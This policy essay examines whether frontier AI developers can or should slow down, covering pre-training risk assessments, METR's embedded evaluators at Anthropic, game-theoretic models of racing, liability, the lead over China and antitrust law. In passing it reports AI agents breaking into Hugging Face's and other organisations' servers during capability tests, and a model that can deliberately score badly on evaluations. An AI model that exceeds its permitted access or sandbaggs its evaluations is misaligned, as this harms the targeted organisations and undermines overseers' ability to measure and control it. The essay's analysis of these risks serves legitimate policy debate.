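The idea predates the incidents. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommended that companies extend their safety frameworks to the models they use internally. METR had already asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. Under METR's approach, a company would not build a model it expected to be more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Amodei's November proposal for risk assessments at the start of training and of internal use would make much of this law.

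Companies have shown that some assessment of internal risk is practical. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside their own companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They did so without an agreement on the pace of development.

An assessment before training can only forecast the model's behaviour, because the model doesn't exist yet. OpenAI describes the research model behind the July attack as comparable in scale to Sol but unusually persistent. A forecast based on size alone could easily have missed that persistence, which was the trait that mattered. The company would have to repeat the assessment during training, as the model's behaviour emerged.

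Earlier testing can also create the danger it is supposed to detect. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins all happened during capability evaluations, with the usual safeguards switched off. Testing earlier means running such evaluations on models that have had less alignment training. Westover also notes that if a bad result can stop a company's work, the company has a reason to avoid tests in which its model might misbehave.

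The sensible response is to contain a test as carefully as any other use of the model. Anthropic now says that test environments increasingly need the same security as its other systems, and OpenAI requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it gives software tools to a model at least as capable as Sol during training or testing. These measures take time and money, which may slow the developer that adopts them, but they don't depend on anyone else adopting them.

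### Evaluators inside the company

Earlier tests do not help outsiders much if only the developer sees the results. Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. In Amodei's description, they check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models, including how the company trains them.

The comparison with bank supervisors is based on the fact that a large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. AI companies likewise know things about their models that they don't want to publish, because criminals or competitors could use the information.

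On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working inside the company, as Amodei had proposed, with access close to that of its own risk teams (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears that evaluators, who may also work for other companies, could leak details of the architecture, but says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it (Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

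METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in a few categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Only METR has this much freedom so far. Anthropic plans two lower levels of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level will see more and can publish without permission.

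Other companies have promised or done less. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that in September OpenAI, which had also promised to take in embedded evaluators, joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House agreement that calls for independent evaluations. Zuckerberg and Huang, who run Meta and Nvidia, reject a slowdown, yet their companies signed. But an independent evaluation can be a brief test of a finished model, which is much easier for a company to allow than employee-level access.

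The terms of access have also been contentious. A few days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR responded with its own requests, including private interviews with staff and disclosure of any limits on access.

### What they can verify and what they cannot stop

Embedded evaluators could check many things that outsiders now take on trust, including whether monitoring covers every evaluation, whether staff are using a model the company has promised to hold back, and whether the company has told the public about its incidents. At OpenAI, one team saw warning signs in May and others handled an alarm in June and a crash in July, but no one connected these events in time. An evaluator with access to all three teams might have done so, though this is a guess.

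But six people can't examine everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. The July investigation partly supports his argument. Three people studied one incident, and the AI agents that helped them wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis.

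Independence is a harder problem. Bank examiners answer to a regulator with legal powers, and the bank doesn't choose them. Anthropic chose METR, and admits that the comparison with banking is imperfect. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Still, an evaluator that depends on companies' invitations has a reason to be tactful, and so far only a law could remove that reason.

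Giving outside evaluators access to models also gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for publicly available models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Most importantly, METR can only publish what it finds at Anthropic. It cannot order the company to stop a training run or withdraw a model from internal use. Publication is also slow. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers about a day after finding Hugging Face credentials, so only automatic controls or an alert employee could have stopped them. METR can also examine only the companies that give it access.

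Embedded evaluators are therefore compatible with both positions, since they would make Zuckerberg's separate evaluations more credible and a promise to slow down easier to verify. Either way, when they find something alarming, the company must still decide whether to stop, knowing that its rivals may continue.

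## Whether one developer can afford to wait

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares a developer's choice between stopping and carrying on to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. How well the comparison fits depends on how much a company itself loses by racing.

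### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies can each wait until they have properly evaluated their next model or race ahead without doing so. If both wait, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. These numbers are invented, and they measure the companies' gains, not the effects on the public.

With these payoffs, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 0 by waiting. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both waited.

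Now subtract an expected cost, L, from racing. It stands for the damages a company may have to pay and the customers it may lose if a poorly tested model misbehaves. One company's payoffs become:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 − L | 2 − L |

If L is below 1, both companies still race. If L is between 1 and 2, each company does best by doing what its rival does, so mutual waiting is stable as long as each trusts the other to wait. If L is above 2, each company does best by waiting, whatever its rival does.

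Zuckerberg's separation view holds only if L is above 2, because he expects each lab to hold back an unsafe model without considering what the others will do.

In the middle range, a company's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to wait. If it puts that probability at p, waiting is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) − L, so waiting is better when p is greater than 2 − L. At L = 1.5 the company has to be more than 50% confident that its rival will wait, and at L = 1.1 more than 90%. Outside evaluators can raise p by confirming that the rival is waiting, and that can be enough to stop the race without a penalty. When L is below 1, verification alone doesn't help, because a company would race even if it were certain that its rival was waiting. An agreement would then need a penalty large enough to push L above 1.

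Trust is harder when more companies are involved. Suppose that a single racer leaves everyone who waits with nothing, and that each of four rivals has an independent 90% chance of waiting. The chance that all four wait is only 66%, which is high enough to justify waiting at L = 1.5 but not at L = 1.3.

Waiting is easier if the companies play many rounds, because each can wait as long as the other does and race in every later round once the other cheats. Even with L at zero, a company that cheats gains 1 once and then loses 1 in every later round, so it does at least as well by waiting if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. But the companies must be able to see each other cheat, and the later rounds must still matter. They would matter much less if the winner of one round could get permanently ahead by using AI to build better AI.

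### What liability adds to the cost of racing

Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside new regulation. In a passage of his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed an AI law. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees because he thinks the incentives are misaligned.

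One reason they don't is that a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose racing adds a probability q of a disaster that would ruin the company, and waiting would cost it a fraction f of its value. The fear of ruin then justifies waiting only if q is greater than f. In another invented example, a company that would lose 1% of its value by waiting six weeks should wait if racing adds more than a 1% chance of ruin. If waiting a year would cost it 30% of its value, its shareholders would do better to race even if racing added a 25% chance of ruin.

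The size of the disaster does not affect this comparison. Once a disaster is large enough to ruin a company, one ten times worse costs the company nothing more, but does ten times as much harm to the public. Liability is therefore weakest as a deterrent against the harms that worry Amodei most.

Problems of proof further weaken the threat of damages. Under the rule Amodei describes, victims have to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused their loss. If they had a 50% chance of succeeding, racing would have to add twice as much risk of disaster for the threat to have the same effect as it would if they were certain to succeed. Courts may also judge what is reasonable partly by what comparable companies do, in which case L would be smaller when everyone races.

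Small losses spread across many victims are also hard to recover in court. If insecure code written by a model cost a million small firms $200 each, the total would be $200 million, but few of them would sue over $200 or be able to trace the loss to a particular model. Combining the claims into one lawsuit would help only if the cause was clear.

Victims cannot sue over harm they don't know about. The organisations that Anthropic contacted after its models broke into their systems had not noticed the break-ins. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired about it.

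Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. Aircraft makers have good reason to expect lawsuits and lost orders after a crash, so L was presumably large. It still failed to deter Boeing, because managers act on the loss they expect, which can be smaller than the loss that follows. One case cannot show how often self-regulation fails, but AI companies have far less experience than Boeing had of how much they would lose from a failure.

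### What customers and investors add

Customers probably account for more of L than courts do, at least for the everyday faults that Zuckerberg's argument fits best, because a user who notices such a fault can switch to another company's agent the same day.

Many safeguards, however, protect other people from the customer, who gets only the inconvenience. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work on defending computer systems, and that it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. A security professional whose proper request is blocked may prefer a competitor with looser checks, so caution can also lose a developer customers.

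Investors' response to Anthropic's training delay seems at first to support Zuckerberg. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. If investors reward delay, waiting may cost a company nothing.

Other explanations for the rise are at least as plausible. Over the preceding weekend there had been unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Amodei also wrote in his essay that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, according to Mynavi News (2026). Investors who sold those shares because Claude looked so capable may have bought Anthropic's for the same reason. Anthropic's share price was also already volatile. The company reached a value of $2 trillion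 on its first day of trading, 19 November, and had since settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Still, the rise suggests that investors did not regard a six-week pause as a disaster.

Nobody has measured L, and it surely varies with the kind of fault. It may well be large enough for Zuckerberg's argument to work for unreliable products. But for a rare catastrophe that mainly harms outsiders, it is hard to see how L could be worth more to a company than keeping its place in the market.

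### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

The main unilateral delays of 2026 came from the two companies whose leaders spoke most openly about the race. This excludes Meta's delay of Muse, which concerned a product.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Longer than two weeks |
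| OpenAI, August | Parts of Astra's development and its release | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Not stated |
| OpenAI, from 28 September | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated |
| Anthropic, autumn | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improved |
| Anthropic, autumn | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Not stated |
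| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

In August OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" because its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks of developing models internally. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, which had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face, because early evidence suggested that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. The decision became public on 7 August and the model came out on 3 September, so the publicly visible delay was less than four weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger example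 of restraint, because OpenAI stopped it when it was already close to release, after its own researchers had voiced concerns.

Amodei called Anthropic's delays to commercial release and internal deployment "costly", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that build and run its models, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The transfers are indefinite, so they could slow Anthropic's capability research long after the six-week delay ends. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

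The training delay is harder to verify. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some models and would now use its time and chips for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a public deception. Both could be partly right. The delay could be genuine and still set a developer back much less than six idle weeks would, because the developer can use the same chips for other work. METR's staff inside Anthropic are well placed to find out.

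OpenAI's delays mostly followed an incident, or evidence that a particular model was dangerous. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted Anthropic's delay. If so, Anthropic's delay is better evidence than OpenAI's that a company will sometimes wait before anything has gone wrong. But it came in the same autumn as the industry's worst run of publicity, when L was probably higher than usual for every developer.

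### Six weeks and a seven-week lead

Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, help test this claim.

Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of capability. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. A leading developer that delays its next model by six weeks can therefore expect to use up most of a typical lead.

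But a company can keep the lead by overtaking its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, which kept the company ahead for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is too small to be statistically meaningful, and this shortens several of the leads. The median of seven weeks is therefore a better measure of how often the top model changes than of how long a company has before it loses its customers.

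The size of the gaps is more informative. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to a separate analysis by Epoch AI. At that rate, a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points. In June 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 161.3 and Anthropic's 161.0, so a delay of that length would have mattered a good deal for the ranking, but much less to most users, since the uncertainty around each score spanned more than ten points.

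Companies have also been much further behind and kept competing. Muse Spark scored 3.3 points below the leader when Meta released it in April 2026, a gap of nearly three months at the average rate of progress. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta came out nine days later and was 9 points behind, or more than seven months, which is longer than Amodei's "few months". However, Meta can pay for its models from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to fund theirs.

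The same wait may put a developer further behind as AI speeds up research. Rodriguez points out that if OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead, but if AI did all the research at Anthropic, a month there could produce several months' worth of today's progress. Anthropic estimated that AI was making its research less than twice as fast in August 2026. If every rival worked at that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would fall behind by at most twelve weeks of progress at the pre-AI pace. If rivals worked at five times the pre-AI pace, it would fall behind by thirty weeks. Rodriguez's conclusion that the gap would keep growing is less certain, because the company could use the same kind of AI once it resumed. But it might have fallen too far behind to attract the money it needed to catch up.

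A developer therefore loses less by waiting early than by waiting late. This is a problem for anyone who relies on developers to slow down on their own when the danger becomes obvious, because by then each of them may have the most to lose by slowing down.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies express more doubt about waiting alone in their written policies than in their recent conduct. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew this commitment in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Its reasoning, quoted in part by Axios, concerned the consequences if one developer paused to put safety measures in place. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios.

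After the revision, Anthropic was no longer obliged to wait, but it still could, and in November it did. A company that believed L was above 2 would have had no reason to drop the promise, since it would have wanted to wait anyway. Anthropic behaved more like a company in the middle range, which is willing to wait but afraid of being the only one to do so.

Besides losing money, such a company might fear that things will go worse if a rival develops advanced AI instead. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's position with illustrative odds. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it develops advanced AI quickly, and only a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping alone then makes a good outcome less likely, even though Anthropic regards a 20% risk as alarming. The argument is valid if the odds are right, but every company in the race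 can believe that it is the careful one, and they can't all be right. The argument also doesn't rule out waiting six weeks, because it applies only to a stop long enough to give away the lead.

OpenAI wrote its concern about rivals into its rules. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez sums this up as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out four conditions. OpenAI would first have to:

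- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level

Under these conditions, the clause does not simply let OpenAI match its worst competitor. If a rival has already made a dangerous ability available to everyone, blocking it in one's own model protects the public less than before. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the least careful developer can still influence how careful OpenAI decides to be. The clause also does not commit OpenAI to stronger safeguards when its rivals adopt them.

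OpenAI's restraint in autumn 2026 did not visibly restrain Anthropic. OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, and six weeks later Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. This does not show that Anthropic cut corners, because it may have had good evidence that its models were safe enough. Under the separation view, it is how things should work when one company waits and another is ready, but a company deciding whether to wait again can expect its rivals to use the time.

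### How long a wait the record supports

The delays of 2026 show that a company can wait briefly, but not that it can wait for the year or two that Amodei wants. A year is nearly nine times as long as Anthropic's delay. A company that had stopped at OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 would have been competing a year later with GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 14 points higher on Epoch's index. No frontier developer has tried a wait anywhere near that long, so there is no direct evidence of how many customers it would keep. Amodei evidently does not intend to try it, and CyberScoop took him to mean that Anthropic would not wait alone while competitors overtook it.

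The companies that waited were also unusually well placed to do so. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. OpenAI also lost time that autumn, so Anthropic was only partly waiting alone. A six-week delay might be much harder for a poorer company that was further behind and whose investors were losing patience, but the public would need that company to wait too.

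After Anthropic slowed some of its work in the summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". That would be the right remedy if L is in the middle range, where companies are willing to wait and mainly need assurance that the others will too. If L is below 1 for long waits, which seems likely for the reasons given above, such pacing would also need a penalty.

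How long a developer has to wait for a proper evaluation depends on when in a model's development it happens. The slowest tests discussed so far, such as a laboratory trial with beginners, take roughly three months. A company that holds back each finished model for three months before release will always be about three months behind, which is roughly where Meta was in April 2026. A rich company can probably withstand that delay even if other companies don't wait.

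The delays add up, however, if a developer must finish evaluating each model before using it to build the next one. Astra followed Sol by about two months. A developer that added three months to every such step would need five months for each generation while its rivals needed two, and it would fall further behind every time.

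## Whether a collective slowdown is workable and worth its cost

A developer that falls behind its rivals whenever it evaluates a model carefully has good reason to want them to slow down too. Critics of a collective slowdown reply that China would not join, that nobody could check whether companies were obeying a limit, and that American companies may not lawfully agree on one. They also distrust the motives of the companies asking for a slowdown and object that it would postpone the benefits of AI.

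### The American lead over China

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). Two weeks later he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). But a country that leads by a lot has room to slow down somewhat, so his conclusion would follow more easily if the lead were small.

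Most estimates put Chinese models months behind the frontier, though the estimates cited here are impressions more than measurements. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could pace AI by itself, describes Chinese models as lagging by "only months". ABC Color's *EE.UU. y China chocan sobre la regulación de la IA* (2026) reports that three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.2, have come close to the most advanced American systems. But Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the West's lead.

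The lag matters even more for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K3. Nobody can recall published weights or force users to keep the safeguards on. If open-weight models trail the frontier by six months, a dangerous ability that every American company withholds may become available to anyone six months later.

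The size of a country's lead limits how far it can delay its own AI progress without being overtaken. Suppose the United States is m months ahead, both countries progress at the same pace, and American developers then slow to a fraction s of that pace. The gap closes by 1 − s months of progress every month, so China draws level after m/(1 − s) months. By then the Americans are m months behind where they would otherwise have been, however sharply they slowed. A six-month lead therefore allows six months of delay, which is less than the year or two Amodei wants. Lifland concludes that the many years he thinks necessary would probably require an international agreement.

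However, China's pace may depend on America's. US security agencies accused Chinese developers in September of "aggressive, malicious" distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). *America First* argues that if Chinese progress relies on American models, slowing the American models may slow both countries without a treaty.

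The calculation can include this dependence. If a share d of China's progress comes from American advances and shrinks in proportion when they slow, the maximum delay rises from m to m/(1 − d). A six-month lead then allows a one-year delay if d is one half, and a two-year delay if d is three quarters. Nobody has measured d, though, and *America First* calls its own argument speculation. Chinese developers might also do more original research if they had less to copy.

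According to the essay, American companies could also slow their public releases while continuing to advance internally, which would preserve their lead. But that would leave the public exposed to the dangers of models in training and internal use, which a slowdown is partly meant to reduce.

Export controls are the other way to protect a lead. In testimony for Anthropic to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors. If controls cut China's pace by a fifth, American developers could slow by a fifth indefinitely without losing ground. If they instead halved their pace, a six-month lead would give them ten extra months, compared with six without controls. Controls work only if they are enforced, and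 The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* mentions scrutiny in November over alleged smuggling of top-end chips.

The China objection also depends on how much slowing someone proposes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%, while America has about ten times as much computing power as China. That estimate covers only modest measures. Even the campaign group Pause AI mainly seeks a complete stop through an international treaty that China would also sign.

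### What Beijing says and what it has agreed to

China's government was no more welcoming than Trump. Asked about Amodei's essay, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and interpreted it as a plan to widen the technological gap by denying China chips, and only then negotiate a slowdown.

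Amodei's text gives some support to that reading. He wrote that his measures, if executed well, would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's version of a Global Times story. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

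Washington could in principle seek China's help on AI safety while restricting its computing power, since rivals have often negotiated arms limits while trying to stay ahead. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute has asked what cooperation would look like in practice under those conditions. The controls that give the United States more time also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

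Chinese officials worry about some of the same dangers. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that the country's cyberspace regulator updated its safety framework to stress monitoring whether AI could move beyond human control. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that models like Anthropic's and OpenAI's could find software vulnerabilities at scale and threaten China's critical infrastructure. He proposed strengthening China's defences rather than slowing the industry.

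Some Chinese AI developers feel the same competitive pressure as their American counterparts. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that if he delayed training, other companies' models would advance anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) also quotes him as distrusting Anthropic and OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply. He is only one researcher, but his post suggests that Chinese developers could accept Amodei's description of the race and still refuse a limit that left Anthropic ahead.

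After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the two governments announced a narrower agreement, which provides for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both official statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The passages on AI set no limits on training, computing power or release.

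Even the hotline needs details, and Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the text defines an incident and who would answer at each end. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said before the leaders' planned meeting in November that he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would help evaluators without slowing anyone down, so both Zuckerberg and Amodei could welcome it. Amodei has applauded the hotline.

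Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If negotiations fail and China is determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down. In practice, the United States would again depend on the size of its lead.

### What an inspector could measure

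Any limit also has to specify what it limits. Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause.

Evidence on existing measurements mostly supports him. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed more than twentyfold depending on how it scored cheating, and the uncertainty around a leading model's score on Epoch AI's index amounts to almost nine months of progress. If a treaty halved the current pace, inspectors would need several years of data to confidently identify a violation. Developers would also have a reason to make their models score badly, and Astra can do this on request.

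An inspector could check limits on how companies develop models instead of measuring capability. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, lists three aspects of frontier development that companies could limit: the computing power used for training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. An inspector with access to a company's records could also see when a model finished training and which staff had used it since.

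Large training runs are hard to hide from such an inspector. Suppose a forbidden run uses 1,000 machines and the inspector checks the records of a random 1% of all the company's machines. The chance that the sample misses all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. But if a forbidden experiment uses only 50 machines, the inspector has about a 60% chance of missing it. Both figures assume that the records are honest and that the company has declared all its machines.

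Small experiments matter because researchers use them to find more efficient methods. Rodriguez compares a ceiling on computing power to a limit on how much fuel a car may use, which works until engineers build a better engine. She gives the example of DeepSeek, whose early 2025 model rivalled the best American ones while reportedly using a fraction of the computing power. A ceiling would have to fall as methods improved, and the inspector would need to know roughly how fast they were improving. This is a milder form of Lambert's problem, because the regulator can set a cautious ceiling without knowing exactly how capable each model is.

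Checking a foreign rival's compliance is much harder than placing METR's staff in an American company. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, suggests using arms-control experience to design verification for countries that distrust each other. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for faster work on the technology for this. *Pacing the Frontier* had also asked for help developing the tools. By the end of November, no government had announced a system that could verify an international limit.

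So the difficulty of measurement is a serious objection to an agreement with China now and to any rule written in terms of capability, but a much weaker objection to a domestic limit on large training runs.

### Why competitors can't simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and naked limits on output, as illegal per se, which means companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

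A promise by competing developers to improve their models more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. In the closest antitrust precedent, from 1978, the National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification would be unlikely to save a pacing agreement that a court classed as a naked restraint.

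The firm also says a court would view a joint promise to slow capability development very differently from an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The second agreement, which is legally safer, is close to what Zuckerberg recommends. Without government help, American law therefore pushes companies towards the separation view, whether or not it is the better policy.

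Amodei acknowledges this, and he asked for government mediation or a waiver of the competition rules. The waiver would let frontier labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies resisted it, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

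Competition experts are also sceptical. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collects expert views from across the political spectrum, found almost no support for a special exemption. One contributor pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Most contributors preferred guidance from the competition agencies, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. Such a letter would give companies some reassurance, but it wouldn't stop a customer or a smaller rival from suing.

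Another contributor doubted that the agencies could approve a slowdown on safety grounds, because they would have to weigh a loss of competition against a benefit unrelated to competition. The 1978 case arguably forbids this, and competition officials have no expertise in judging such a benefit.

Regulation avoids most of these difficulties with competition law, because companies that separately obey a law have not made an agreement with each other. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the "most effective method of pacing", partly because it covers those that would never volunteer. But any waiver, letter or statute would have to come from a government whose president says there will be no brakes.

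### Who gains from the rules

Critics distrust a private pact partly because they distrust the companies that want it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies, because only established ones can afford to comply, and that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, sees a more immediate benefit. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and most business customers don't use the newest ones. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, she says a slowdown would let developers earn more from the models they already have, just as investors begin to look closely at their accounts. Amodei published his essay about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Karpf notes that by then the company was advertising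 a potential market of $30 trillion and had been profitable for two quarters in a row.

But Amodei held this position before the share sale. Alberto notes that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose any, and even The American Conservative traces his calls for testing and auditing to his 2023 Senate testimony. This makes it unlikely that he invented the concern for investors, but it doesn't show that the rules he wants would hurt Anthropic.

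A motive also does not settle whether an argument is sound, but it should affect how far we trust claims that only the interested party can check, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. Outside investigators examined the records of the July attack, so even someone who disbelieved everything Anthropic said about itself would still have to explain that attack.

The charge of capture is most useful as a guide to designing the rules. A rule that lets every developer improve by the same amount each year keeps the leader in front for as long as it lasts, whereas a fixed ceiling on training makes the leader wait while the others catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain much less from a ceiling. Rules that apply only above a very large amount of computing power would also spare most new companies the expense of complying, though not those trying to compete at the frontier.

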